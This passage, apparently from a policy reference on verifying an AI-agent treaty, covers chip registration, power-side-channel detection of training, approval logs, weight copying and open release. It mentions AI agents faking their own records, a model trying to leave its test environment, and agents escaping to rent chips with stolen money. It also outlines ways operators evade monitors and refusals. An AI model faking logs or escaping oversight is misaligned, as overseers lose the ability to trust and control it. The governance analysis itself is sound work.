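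Even the shared figure of 10²⁴ operations has a different meaning in each text. Miotti's treaty defines an operation as a calculation with 32-bit numbers. Developers commonly train with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that most of its computation did not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total.

### Finding the chips

Under the current draft, chips form a single group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore exceed the limit of 16. Governments would have 120 days to bring all such groups into declared facilities and to file a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip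 would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a data centre. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

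Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Inspectors would start with the sales records of manufacturers and dealers, but those records stop being useful once a smuggler has the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody knows much about where the chips went.

A large data centre, such as one with 10,000 H100s, is recognisable in satellite images by its size, electrical equipment and heat. A government could try to hide one in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking buildings against their plans, including during construction, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

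The table shows how Scher and colleagues expect the search to go. The times in the second column assume the chips run at half their peak speed.

| Size of group, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding all such groups | Most useful methods for foreign inspectors, besides declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
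| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, the black market, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, the black market, whistleblowers |

The draft's main text is stricter than this timetable. It gives governments 120 days to find every group above the limit, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest. A government that followed the timetable would breach the agreement from the fifth month. Drafters should stagger the legal deadlines too, starting with the largest sites.

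### Detecting a large training run

Inspectors could monitor a known data centre's electricity use for signs that its owner is secretly training a large model. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no such steady rhythm because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

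Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the site's main supply could pick out this rhythm. The meter needs only two readings a second, and inspectors can keep it out of the operator's control. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to catch at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at a compliant site, so inspectors would have to look at longer periods before accusing anyone.

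They also tried eight ways of hiding a training run, and only one worked against their method. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, hiding a run also took 93 to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

These results are encouraging for such a cheap device, but nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a real data centre. Other kinds of work can have a similar rhythm and set off the alarm. Inspectors also cannot tell from the rhythm how many operations a run has used, so they would have to estimate that from the number of chips and the length of the run.

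A sensor on one chip's power cable gives a more detailed signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and non-AI work apart on a single Nvidia H200. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current while a chip did the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of forbidden work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

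One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. Kimpson's test also used just one chip and a model about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If the test's alarm rate held across 10,000 chips, though, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many sensors together.

The weak point of his method is the initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can run some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but this does not expose every corrupted recording.

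Chips could also contain a meter that records how much computing they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a meter, ideally in a protected part of the chip. It would suit a limit expressed in operations better than any power sensor. But according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), today's chips provide little data that an outsider can trust, and a resourceful owner can modify the chips.

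Readings that chips already produce are still useful for checking an operator who is not trying to hide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognise AI training from more than 1,400 records of these readings. Kimpson and colleagues report that a classifier of this type reached 98% accuracy, but only 43 to 87% on the disguised jobs that were hardest to detect.

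Scher and colleagues think secure reporting chips are two to five years away, and companies would then need more time to install them. Until the chips are installed, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors at the data centres. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

Inspectors can also check a company's account of its work by repeating some of the work. Suppose a company declares that it used 5,000 chips for a week to train a model that reads medical scans. The inspectors choose a few hours of that week, repeat the calculations in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the trusted centre would ideally report only whether the results matched. The centre would still need the company's code,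 and might need new hardware or very strict security to prevent leaks. Inspectors also can't use this method to find jobs that the company never declared.

### Identifying stored models

An inspector can identify a stored model by calculating its hash, a short code that a program derives from the contents of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so the inspector can compare the code with the hashes of known models, using ordinary, free software and without studying the weights. However, even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, and encryption hides the contents of the file. Inspectors could instead run the model and compare its answers with those of a known one, but they would need much more access.

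Inspectors would also struggle to show that a site does not hold a forbidden model. A stored model uses no AI chips and almost no electricity. Copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 minutes. Scher and colleagues propose giving a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, but someone inside could still transfer the model over the network.

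This may be why the current draft is lenient about existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think stopping people from using these models is not feasible, so they restrict further training instead. Miotti's 2023 treaty forbids possession as well. It would criminalise people who had forgotten they had an old model on a hard drive, unless governments wrote an exception into their laws.

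### Checking whether agents wait for approval

Suppose two companies use the same coding agent, with a ten-hour time horizon, through the same data centre. At one company a programmer approves the important steps, while at the other the programmer has turned approvals off. Only the second company breaks the sample clause, but both use the same weights and chips, and a power meter records inference in both cases. The scaffold that asks for approval may run on the programmers' own laptops. In that case, the data centre receives and returns text, and an inspector there cannot tell the two companies apart.

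Inspection suits a ban on training much better than a ban on autonomy, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time, follows a recognisable pattern, and produces results that inspectors can reproduce. Inspectors may even be able to prevent such runs. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running an existing model) does, so Scher and colleagues suggest fitting slow cables to data centres that should only do inference. Slow cables would not stop an unsupervised agent, which needs only inference.

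OpenAI's test in July would have passed all of these checks on training, because the agents' work would have looked like ordinary inference from outside.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI system is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and they say controls on inference would have to be more invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. It also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge technically.

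To enforce a ban on autonomy, inspectors would have to rely mainly on logs of what agents do. A useful log would record each action the agent requested, what the person reviewing the request saw, what she decided and how long she took. Many AI companies already monitor how customers use their models, for example to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete this monitoring is.

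Some of the July agents faked parts of their own records, so the log must be kept where the agent cannot reach it. Even an accurate log would not show whether the person approving a request understood it. An inspector could look for suspicious patterns, such as 200 approvals in ten minutes, and plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

An inspector can partly check an agent's logs by re-running the same model on the recorded inputs and seeing whether it could have produced the recorded outputs. She cannot repeat the whole job, because the shop's website will have changed since the agent worked on it. Re-running the model would expose some faked logs, but it would not show whether a human was paying attention.

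### How many jobs to sample

No inspectorate could read every log, so it would have to choose jobs at random. Suppose a fraction *f* of all jobs breaks the ban, inspectors examine *n* of them, and they recognise a violation with probability *d* when they see one. Each job they examine then has a chance *fd* of exposing a violation. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

If one job in a thousand breaks the ban (*f* = 0.001), a sample of 3,000 gives these results:

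| Chance of recognising a violation (*d*) | Chance of finding at least one in 3,000 jobs | Jobs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 78% | About 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 26% | About 30,000 |

An inspector who re-runs a training job might come close to the top row, but one who reads approval logs will probably do much worse, because a careless approval and a careful one can look identical. The inspectorate would then need a far larger sample to be equally sure.

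Even a low rate of false alarms can make most accusations wrong. If inspectors wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent jobs, they will make about three false accusations in a sample of 3,000. With *d* = 0.5, they would also find one or two real violations on average, so about two thirds of their accusations would be wrong. A company that had never broken the rules would have a 95% chance of being accused at least once in a sample of this size.

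A flag should therefore lead to a second check by a different method before anyone informs other governments. If the second check wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, the expected number of wrong accusations would fall from three to 0.03. But the second check could also miss real violations, which would lower *d*.

The formula assumes that inspectors can choose from all the jobs. If the operator leaves every forbidden job out of the log, *f* is zero among the logged jobs, and inspectors will find nothing however many they examine. To catch this, they could compare the logs with the total work the chips have done, much as the IAEA compares nuclear accounts with measured material. If the chips did noticeably more work than the logged jobs would require, some jobs are missing. This comparison would not catch small amounts of cheating,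 though. If forbidden jobs make up 0.1% of the work and the measurements are accurate to within 1%, the error could be ten times the amount the inspectors are looking for.

### Trade secrets

AI companies would have good reason to worry about what inspectors might see, because a developer's code and training data are among its most valuable secrets, and a customer's logs may contain medical records or passwords.

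The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes some protections for sensitive data. Inspectors would examine it under supervision, the site would record who had looked at it, and nobody could take a storage device away. During challenge inspections, inspectors could pass on only information relevant to the agreement. However, another part of the draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A company in either country that submitted its training code for approval could therefore expect the other country's government to receive it.

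The previous version was better for companies because its agency would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The change makes sense if neither Washington nor Beijing would trust an international body to judge the other, but it would also make both governments more reluctant to sign. As a compromise, inspectors from both countries could examine the material together on site and send only their conclusions home. This would resemble the OPCW's managed access.

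Technology could reduce the conflict. A power meter shows roughly what kind of work a site is doing without exposing any code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected part of the chip and could let a company prove particular facts about a job without showing the code or data. Both are more helpful for checking training than for checking approvals, because an inspector has to see the approval request to judge whether a person understood what an agent was about to do.

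### Military sites

Intelligence agencies and armed forces own large groups of chips too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that by the time governments want such an agreement, details of the work their chips do may be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Miotti's 2023 treaty bans both civilian and military systems, but gives little detail on how to check the military ones. Under the current draft, sensitive sites would still have to show compliance, but with more automated equipment and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may see this as unfair. The reduced access would also make these sites the obvious place for a government to cheat.

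If the inspectorate could not check a site well enough, the draft would require the owner to switch off its AI chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This is a sensible fallback because an inactive computer reveals few secrets. But an army seems unlikely to agree to this during a crisis, when it would most want to use its agents.

Challenge inspections would not solve the problem either, because the whole Executive Council would have to consent to them. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory. In the previous version, a majority of 15 members could have approved an inspection even if either country objected. No single country has a veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention either. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other. This would probably reveal a very large secret data centre,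 but it would be much less likely to reveal that the operators of a known military data centre had turned off its agents' approval prompts.

### An inspection clause

The sample clause needs rules for logs as well as chips. These paragraphs, again an invention for this reference, would follow the duty to register large groups of chips:

> (4) Anyone who runs a covered agent on registered chips shall keep a log of its actions and the human decisions that allowed them, in a form that neither the agent nor the operator can alter. (5) Inspectors may examine jobs they choose at random, test the people who give approvals, and compare the logs with the total work the chips have done. These powers apply equally to military sites. (6) Inspectors shall not disclose what they see, except to report a breach they have confirmed by a second method.

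The company that hosts the model would probably keep the log for the shop's coding agent. The programmer's scaffold would have to send the company a record of each approval, and the company would have to refuse to run covered agents for scaffolds that did not. This would be a nuisance for customers who write their own scaffolds, but it would put most of the burden on a few large companies that inspectors can visit. If the shop instead ran an open-weight model on a few chips in its own office, it would not have to register anything or keep a log.

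## How cheap copying weakens both comparisons

A business that runs an open-weight model in its own office escapes the inspection clause because it has its own copy of the weights. The chemical and nuclear treaties never had this problem because nobody can copy nerve agent or plutonium.

### A trillion parameters for anyone to download

On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone can now download the model, change it and run it.

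Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It uses only 49 billion of them for each token, or 52 billion counting its input and output layers, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Each token goes through four of the model's 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one that every token uses. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need a different four.

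At one byte per parameter, Large 4's weights take up about 1.05 terabytes. A ten-gigabit connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying them takes 14 minutes. Many connections are slower. In a guide to running the previous model, Large 3, Spheron allows one to two hours for its 675 gigabytes. At that speed, Large 4 would take about one and a half to three hours.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for the whole model with 230 gigabytes to spare. Compressed versions need less. In *Mistral Large 4*, Lautier describes a version of about 610 gigabytes that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 chips, each with a little over twice the speed and memory of an H100. The smallest version described in Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne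 za darmo* (2026) takes up 298 gigabytes, and Hugging Face's staff confirmed that the model runs on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produces about 15 tokens a second there. Lautier warns that nobody has publicly measured how much ability the model loses under the heaviest compression.

Nuclear material is far harder to make and move. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel, and enriching uranium requires halls full of centrifuges. A second bomb needs about as much material as the first, while a second copy of Large 4 takes only another 14 minutes. If everyone with the file passed it on once every 14 minutes, one copy would become 1,024 in two hours and 20 minutes.

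### How many agents 16 chips could run

The simplest way to estimate how many agents sixteen H100s can run is to count operations. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so Large 4 needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is enough for about 163,000 tokens a second. If each agent produces 40 tokens a second, they can run about 4,100 agents at once.

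This is an upper bound, since chips spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. NVIDIA's figures for Large 3 allow a more realistic estimate. The company reports that its newer GB200 system produces more than five million tokens a second per megawatt, at 40 tokens a second per user, with up to ten times the performance of the older H200. If 16 older chips and their servers draw about 20 kilowatts and run at a tenth of the GB200's efficiency, they produce about 10,000 tokens a second, enough for 250 agents at 40 tokens a second each. NVIDIA sells both systems and presumably chose favorable test conditions.

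Memory may be a tighter limit. To avoid reprocessing all earlier tokens for each new one, a model stores some numbers about each token. ApX lists 61 layers for Large 3, each storing 512 numbers per token. If Large 4 does the same and each number takes one byte, an agent working with 100,000 tokens of code and notes needs about 3.1 gigabytes of memory for these numbers.

| Basis of the estimate | Main assumptions | Agents at once |
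|---|---|---|
| Operations | Chips always at full speed | About 4,100 |
| Speed of Large 3 | A tenth of the GB200's efficiency; 20 kilowatts | About 250 |
| Spare memory | All 230 gigabytes available; 100,000 tokens per agent | About 70 |
| Spare memory with a safety margin | 12% of memory left free, as in Spheron's sample set-up | About 24 |

An agent that used the model's full context of a million tokens would need ten times as much memory, and only seven would fit in the spare 230 gigabytes. But agents often wait for a test or a download to finish, so an operator could run more of them by switching between them. A fair guess for 16 chips is a few dozen to a few hundred agents. That is far fewer than the 1,200 on the July message board, but still a lot for equipment that nobody would have to register.

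### Deletion and theft

Inspectors can count a state's chemical shells and watch them burn. They can also watch a company erase a drive holding an AI model's weights, but that doesn't show whether copies remain on other drives. If there were 50 copies and inspectors had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they would find all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Even at 99% per copy, they would miss at least one about 40% of the time.

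A missed copy also matters more than a missed shell. A government that secretly keeps one shell out of a thousand has kept a thousandth of its arsenal, while one that keeps a single copy of a model can remake the other 999 the same day. A treaty can still require deletion, because most companies obey the law and an employee may report one that does not. But no government should assume that a rival has given up a model because inspectors saw it erase a copy.

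Theft poses a similar problem, because the owner still has the weights after a thief copies them. The only traces may be a burst of outgoing data or an entry in an access log, and a skilled thief will try to disguise both. The owner could therefore truthfully declare that none of its weights are missing while a criminal group runs the same model elsewhere.

The thief could also be an agent. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that, according to Mistral's vice president of science, Large 4 tried to go beyond its testing environment, but the company had expected this and prevented it. After Mistral published the weights later that month, copies could exist outside the company's control without the model escaping.

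### A permitted model can change

Unlike a stock of sarin, a stock of model weights can become more dangerous because someone publishes a computer program. Suppose inspectors test an open-weight model with the best scaffold available and measure a time horizon of six hours, with the whole interval below eight. The model is legal, and 100,000 people download it. Two months later a programmer publishes a better scaffold, which raises the horizon to nine hours. Every copy can now power a covered agent, although the weights have not changed.

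People can also train the weights further. Between the preview and the final release, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on tasks they complete by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Lautier. Anyone who tested the preview would have learned little about the model that people downloaded. Few owners of 16 chips could match Mistral's training, but a company or government with a larger cluster could continue where Mistral stopped.

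A model's outputs can also help train another model. In this method, called distillation, the user collects the first model's worked solutions and trains the second to produce similar ones. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so 100,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $2,100. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Sixteen H100s could do that in a few hours, and the number of operations is less than a fiftieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require permission.

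The smaller model would probably learn only part of what the larger one can do, and mostly on tasks like those in the examples. Distillation would still make it harder for a treaty to keep track of capable models, because a customer can use a model's answers to train another model. Buying electricity from a reactor gives no such help in building another reactor. A supervised service that might replace the NPT's promise of peaceful technology would therefore spread some of the ability it was meant to contain. The provider could look for customers who request thousands of solutions to similar problems, but a patient customer could try to avoid notice by splitting the requests among several accounts.

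### How far open models are behind

A ban that covers only closed models is more useful if open-weight models are well behind them. Mistral's Large 4 ranks fifth among open models on a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Lautier, and News.at reports that Chinese models are ahead of it. It does better at programming. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it in blind code comparisons that Mistral cites.

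For a treaty, the gap between open models and the leader is most usefully measured in time. If time horizons double every four months, an open model three months behind the leader has about 59% of its horizon, one six months behind has 35%, and one a year behind has 12.5%. However low these percentages are, the sample clause uses a fixed limit, so a lag only determines when open models will reach it. Claude Opus 4.6, with a best estimate of 12 hours for its time horizon, came out in February 2026. If open models trail by nine months or less, somebody has probably already published one that matches it. If they trail by a year, governments have until about February 2027.

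The scores Mistral advertises are not time horizons, so they do not show whether Large 4 would be a covered agent. A treaty inspectorate would have to test the model before anyone could tell how the clause would affect the model's users.

For cyberattacks, a lag in ability may also give a false sense of security. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. The result reflects the models' willingness more than their skill, but an attacker who cannot get around a better closed model's refusals will prefer a weaker model that complies.

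Large 4 has safeguards too, and Mistral says it refuses 96.6% of malicious requests. A person who rewords a request 20 times would still have about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. Mistral also warns that the protections on its own service do not automatically come with the downloaded weights, so people who run the model themselves have to add their own, which an attacker will not do.

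### Limits on training buy less each year

Copying would matter less if the treaty could keep new models from reaching the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft limits training compute for this reason, but those limits become less effective as better methods reduce the compute needed. The next table applies the roughly threefold yearly fall in computing needs to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, and assumes that someone trains it on the 16 H100s that the draft would leave unregistered.

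| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, such a run would need no permission, because it would fall below 10²² operations. Better bomb designs can reduce the amount of plutonium needed, but not by a factor of three every year.

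It will take longer before small sites can train the most capable models. Four years from now, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would still take about two and a half years on 16 chips. The number of operations needed may also stop falling threefold each year, especially if the treaty restricts research into training methods, and some improvements may only help in large runs. Drafters could have the training limits fall on a fixed schedule, for example to a third of the previous limit each year, and require a vote to stop the reductions. The limits would then keep pace with the trend, but the treaty would gradually cover universities and small companies.

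### A treaty about things that reproduce

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned weapons made from germs and toxins since 1975, is a closer precedent for banning something easily copied than the chemical weapons or nuclear treaties are. A laboratory with a single vial of anthrax can grow more, so the size of a state's declared stock is a poor guide to how much it could have next month.

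The convention has no inspection body. According to Wasil and colleagues, it relies on states' commitments, voluntary exchanges of information and regular conferences. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations, but there is no formal process for inspecting the suspect's laboratories. The United States rejected one proposed method of verification over concerns about proprietary information, and AI companies would raise the same objection.

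The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly developed biological weapons anyway. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, and the most important of them fled to Britain in 1989. Wasil and colleagues treat this as evidence that self-reporting is worth little without verification.

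Inspectors might not have found a hidden vial of germs, but the Soviet biological weapons programme also included factories, and growing germs by the tonne takes large tanks that are much easier to find. A model's weights are easy to hide, like the vial, while a data centre full of agents is easier to find, like the factory. Inspectors who could not find every copy of a model might still find anyone using it on a large scale.

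The comparison with biological weapons makes a ban on AI agents look easier than it would be, for two reasons. Growing a dangerous germ takes skill, and a culture can weaken or die in storage, while anyone who has an agent's files can copy them perfectly. Most armies also have little interest in germ weapons, because they are hard to aim and may infect the army's own soldiers, whereas customers pay for unsupervised agents.

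The convention still had some use for its members. Because it made the programme illegal, the Soviet government had to hide it, and the people who ran it knew they were breaking their country's promise. Some of them eventually disclosed it. The people who run a copied model also know they have it, even when it leaves no physical trace. A treaty on agents should therefore make disclosure easier by legally protecting anyone who reports a breach and giving them a direct way to reach the inspectors.

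### What copying does not make cheap

Supporters of a ban can reply that a file does nothing until someone runs it. Running 1,200 agents on Large 4, each with 100,000 tokens of working text, would take about 60 H100s if the agents shared one copy of the weights. Scher and colleagues' draft would require that many chips to be in a monitored facility. An operator could hide the chips in separate groups of 16, but each group would need its own copy of the weights. Running the same 1,200 agents would then take 17 groups, or 272 chips, worth about $8.5 million at 2025 prices. The groups would also break the rule that chips working on the same job count as one group.

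A million such agents would need about 39,000 H100s, which would cost more than $1 billion. Satellites could spot a data centre of that size. So a ban has a reasonable chance of stopping a company from secretly replacing a country's office workers with unsupervised agents, but very little chance of stopping a gang from running 50 of them.

Training new leading models also still takes a lot of computing power. Mistral used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4, equivalent to somewhat under 9,000 H100s. A cluster of that size performs 10²⁴ operations in about 32 hours, by the calculation behind Scher and colleagues' search timetable. Someone with only the 16 unregistered chips could copy Large 4 in minutes but would need many years to train its equivalent from scratch by today's methods. If the treaty stopped large training runs and new open releases, the published models would still improve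 through better scaffolds and further training, but probably much more slowly than now.

This reply is a strong answer to the concern about mass use but a weaker one to the concern about escape. An escaped agent might not need to buy chips, because it could rent them with stolen money or break into computers that already have them. No one knows how many agents a serious attack requires, and the number that took part in July is a poor guide to what a smaller, better organised group could do.

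A ban that only delays dangerous agents can still be worth having. Cohen and colleagues want time for researchers to learn how to build planning agents safely, and a few years might be enough. But a government would have to use those years for that research, and it should not tell its citizens that dangerous agents no longer exist.

### Securing the weights that are still secret

The best chance of keeping closed models from spreading is to prevent the first theft. Defenders have an advantage because a model's weights are much larger than its normal output. Sixteen chips that produce 10,000 tokens a second send out only about 40 kilobytes of text each second. If the connection could carry no more than that, copying 1.05 terabytes of weights would take about 300 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. A version compressed to 298 gigabytes would take 86 days.

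The cap on outgoing data has to apply to each small group of chips, because a site with 10,000 chips could legitimately send 25 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could remove the full model in under 12 hours. Companies sometimes have to move weights between data centres, so the rule needs an exception that two or more people must approve. The cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, but locked server rooms and searches at the exits would make that harder.

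These measures protect only unpublished weights. They are also somewhat inconvenient for companies, so a treaty should require them of every company. States would have a selfish reason to agree, since no government wants to pay for a model that its rivals can steal.

### Limiting open release

Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can undo, so it deserves the strictest test. Mistral's release schedule is a modest precedent. The company offered a preview through its servers in early October and, according to Cybernews, gave cybersecurity experts and government authorities a less restricted version to test. It held back the weights until late in the month. A treaty could require a much longer gap between preview and publication, and let independent inspectors refuse publication.

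Inspectors would have to judge what the model could become by removing its safeguards, training it further and trying the best scaffolds, because its users will do all three. They should also leave a margin for future improvements. If the limit for covered agents is eight hours, the limit for publishing weights might be two hours.

Existing law is much weaker. The EU exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk. According to News.at, Mistral does not state in its documents how Large 4 is classified.

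Keeping research secret has a mixed record. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish their work on fission. Grace, cited in Hatz's review, finds that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, although his efforts probably contributed to later censorship. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation requires. A ban on publishing model weights is narrower than a ban on publishing ideas, and easier to enforce, because people who only want to understand the science have no use for the weights.

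Restrictions on open release would hurt people with good reasons to want their own copy. A hospital or bank can run Large 4 itself, without sending confidential files to another company. Countries also worry about losing access to foreign services, with some reason, because the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026. Mistral argues that network defenders need models that will demonstrate an attack, which closed models often refuse to do. A treaty could meet part of this demand by letting approved hosts in each country run covered models under inspection. The hospital would still have to trust a host, but it could choose one under its own country's laws.

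### Checking who rents the chips

Most people who download Large 4 will not have half a million dollars' worth of chips. They will have to rent them, so a cloud company can ask who they are and what they intend to run. Mistral's licence already requires a separate agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service. Mistral's list of licensed hosts would give inspectors a starting point, though a criminal host probably wouldn't apply for a licence.

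A provider could check the hashes of files that customers load, refuse to run covered agents without the required log of approvals, and report customers who repeatedly rent just under the registration threshold. A customer could disguise the file, use a stolen identity to get past the simplest checks, or rent 16 chips from each of five companies that do not share their records. But someone who uses false papers and spreads the work over five providers can be caught in more ways than someone who rents 80 chips under his own name.

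Such checks cannot cover the Apple computer, but it produces only 15 tokens a second, so matching the estimated output of the 16 H100s would take more than 600 of these computers. A few people with desktop computers could therefore run a few slow agents, and a treaty would have to allow this or require monitoring of private homes.

These paragraphs, again an invention for this reference, would add the limits to the sample clause:

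> (7) Nobody may publish a model's weights unless the testing body has removed the model's safeguards, trained it further, run it with the best available scaffold, and shown that its time horizon is below two hours. (8) Anyone who holds the weights of a covered agent shall keep them at a registered site, limit how fast data can leave each group of chips there, and report a suspected theft within 24 hours. (9) Anyone who rents out AI chips shall verify the customer's identity and refuse to run a covered agent without the log required by paragraph 4. (10) Every state shall protect people who report a breach.

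Under paragraph 7, Mistral could not have published Large 4 on 29 October without a result from the testing body. If the treaty came into force now, the paragraph would apply only to Large 4's successors, and the shop could still download Large 4. If the shop rented chips to run a covered agent, its provider would have to ask for the approval log. If it ran the agent on a computer under the programmer's desk, turning off the approval prompts would still be illegal, but the inspectors would probably learn of it only if the agent caused damage or a colleague reported her.

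## Getting states to join, comply and stay

The sample clause binds only governments that accept it, and each would give up something a rival might secretly keep. Whether a government signs and later complies depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two states and four outcomes

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose either to supervise agents that exceed the treaty's limit, which we call restraint, or to run them unsupervised. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A, using invented numbers in points per year. If B has the same outlook, its values are the same with the roles swapped.

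| A's choice | B's choice | Value to A if it mainly wants an advantage over B | Value to A if it mainly fears losing control of its agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 6 | 6 |
| Runs agents | Restraint | 10 | 2 |
| Restraint | Runs agents | 0 | 0 |
| Runs agents | Runs agents | 3 | 1 |

Two states that mainly want an advantage over each other face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by running agents, whatever the other does. It gets 10 points instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the other does not. Both therefore run agents and get 3 points each, although they would each have got 6 if both had held back.

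A state that mainly fears losing control of agents doesn't want to be the only one running them, since the first to escape could be its own. But it doesn't want to be the only one holding back either. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other state will too. Two such governments could keep an agreement with fairly modest reassurance. If only one has this fear, the other will run agents, and the first will then do the same. Convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger therefore achieves little.

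Inspections can make compliance the better choice for a state that wants an advantage. Suppose B starts running agents as soon as it catches A cheating, so that A gets 3 points instead of 10. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating earns A an average of 10 − 7*q* points, and A does better to comply once *q* is above about 57%. That detection rate would be hard to reach under a ban on autonomy, because inspectors who read approval logs would probably miss many violations.

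Whether A gains by cheating also depends on how quickly B responds. Suppose B always detects the cheating, but takes some months to notice and some more to build comparable agents. A earns 10 points a year during this delay and 3 a year afterwards. Over five years, A earns more by cheating than by complying only if the delay is longer than about 26 months. Over two years, a delay of just over ten months is enough.

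Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If China needed five months to notice American cheating and seven to catch up, the United States would have a year's advantage. On the numbers above, the United States would not benefit from cheating at the start of a five-year treaty, but it would once fewer than 28 months remained. A fixed end date therefore makes an agreement less stable as the date approaches.

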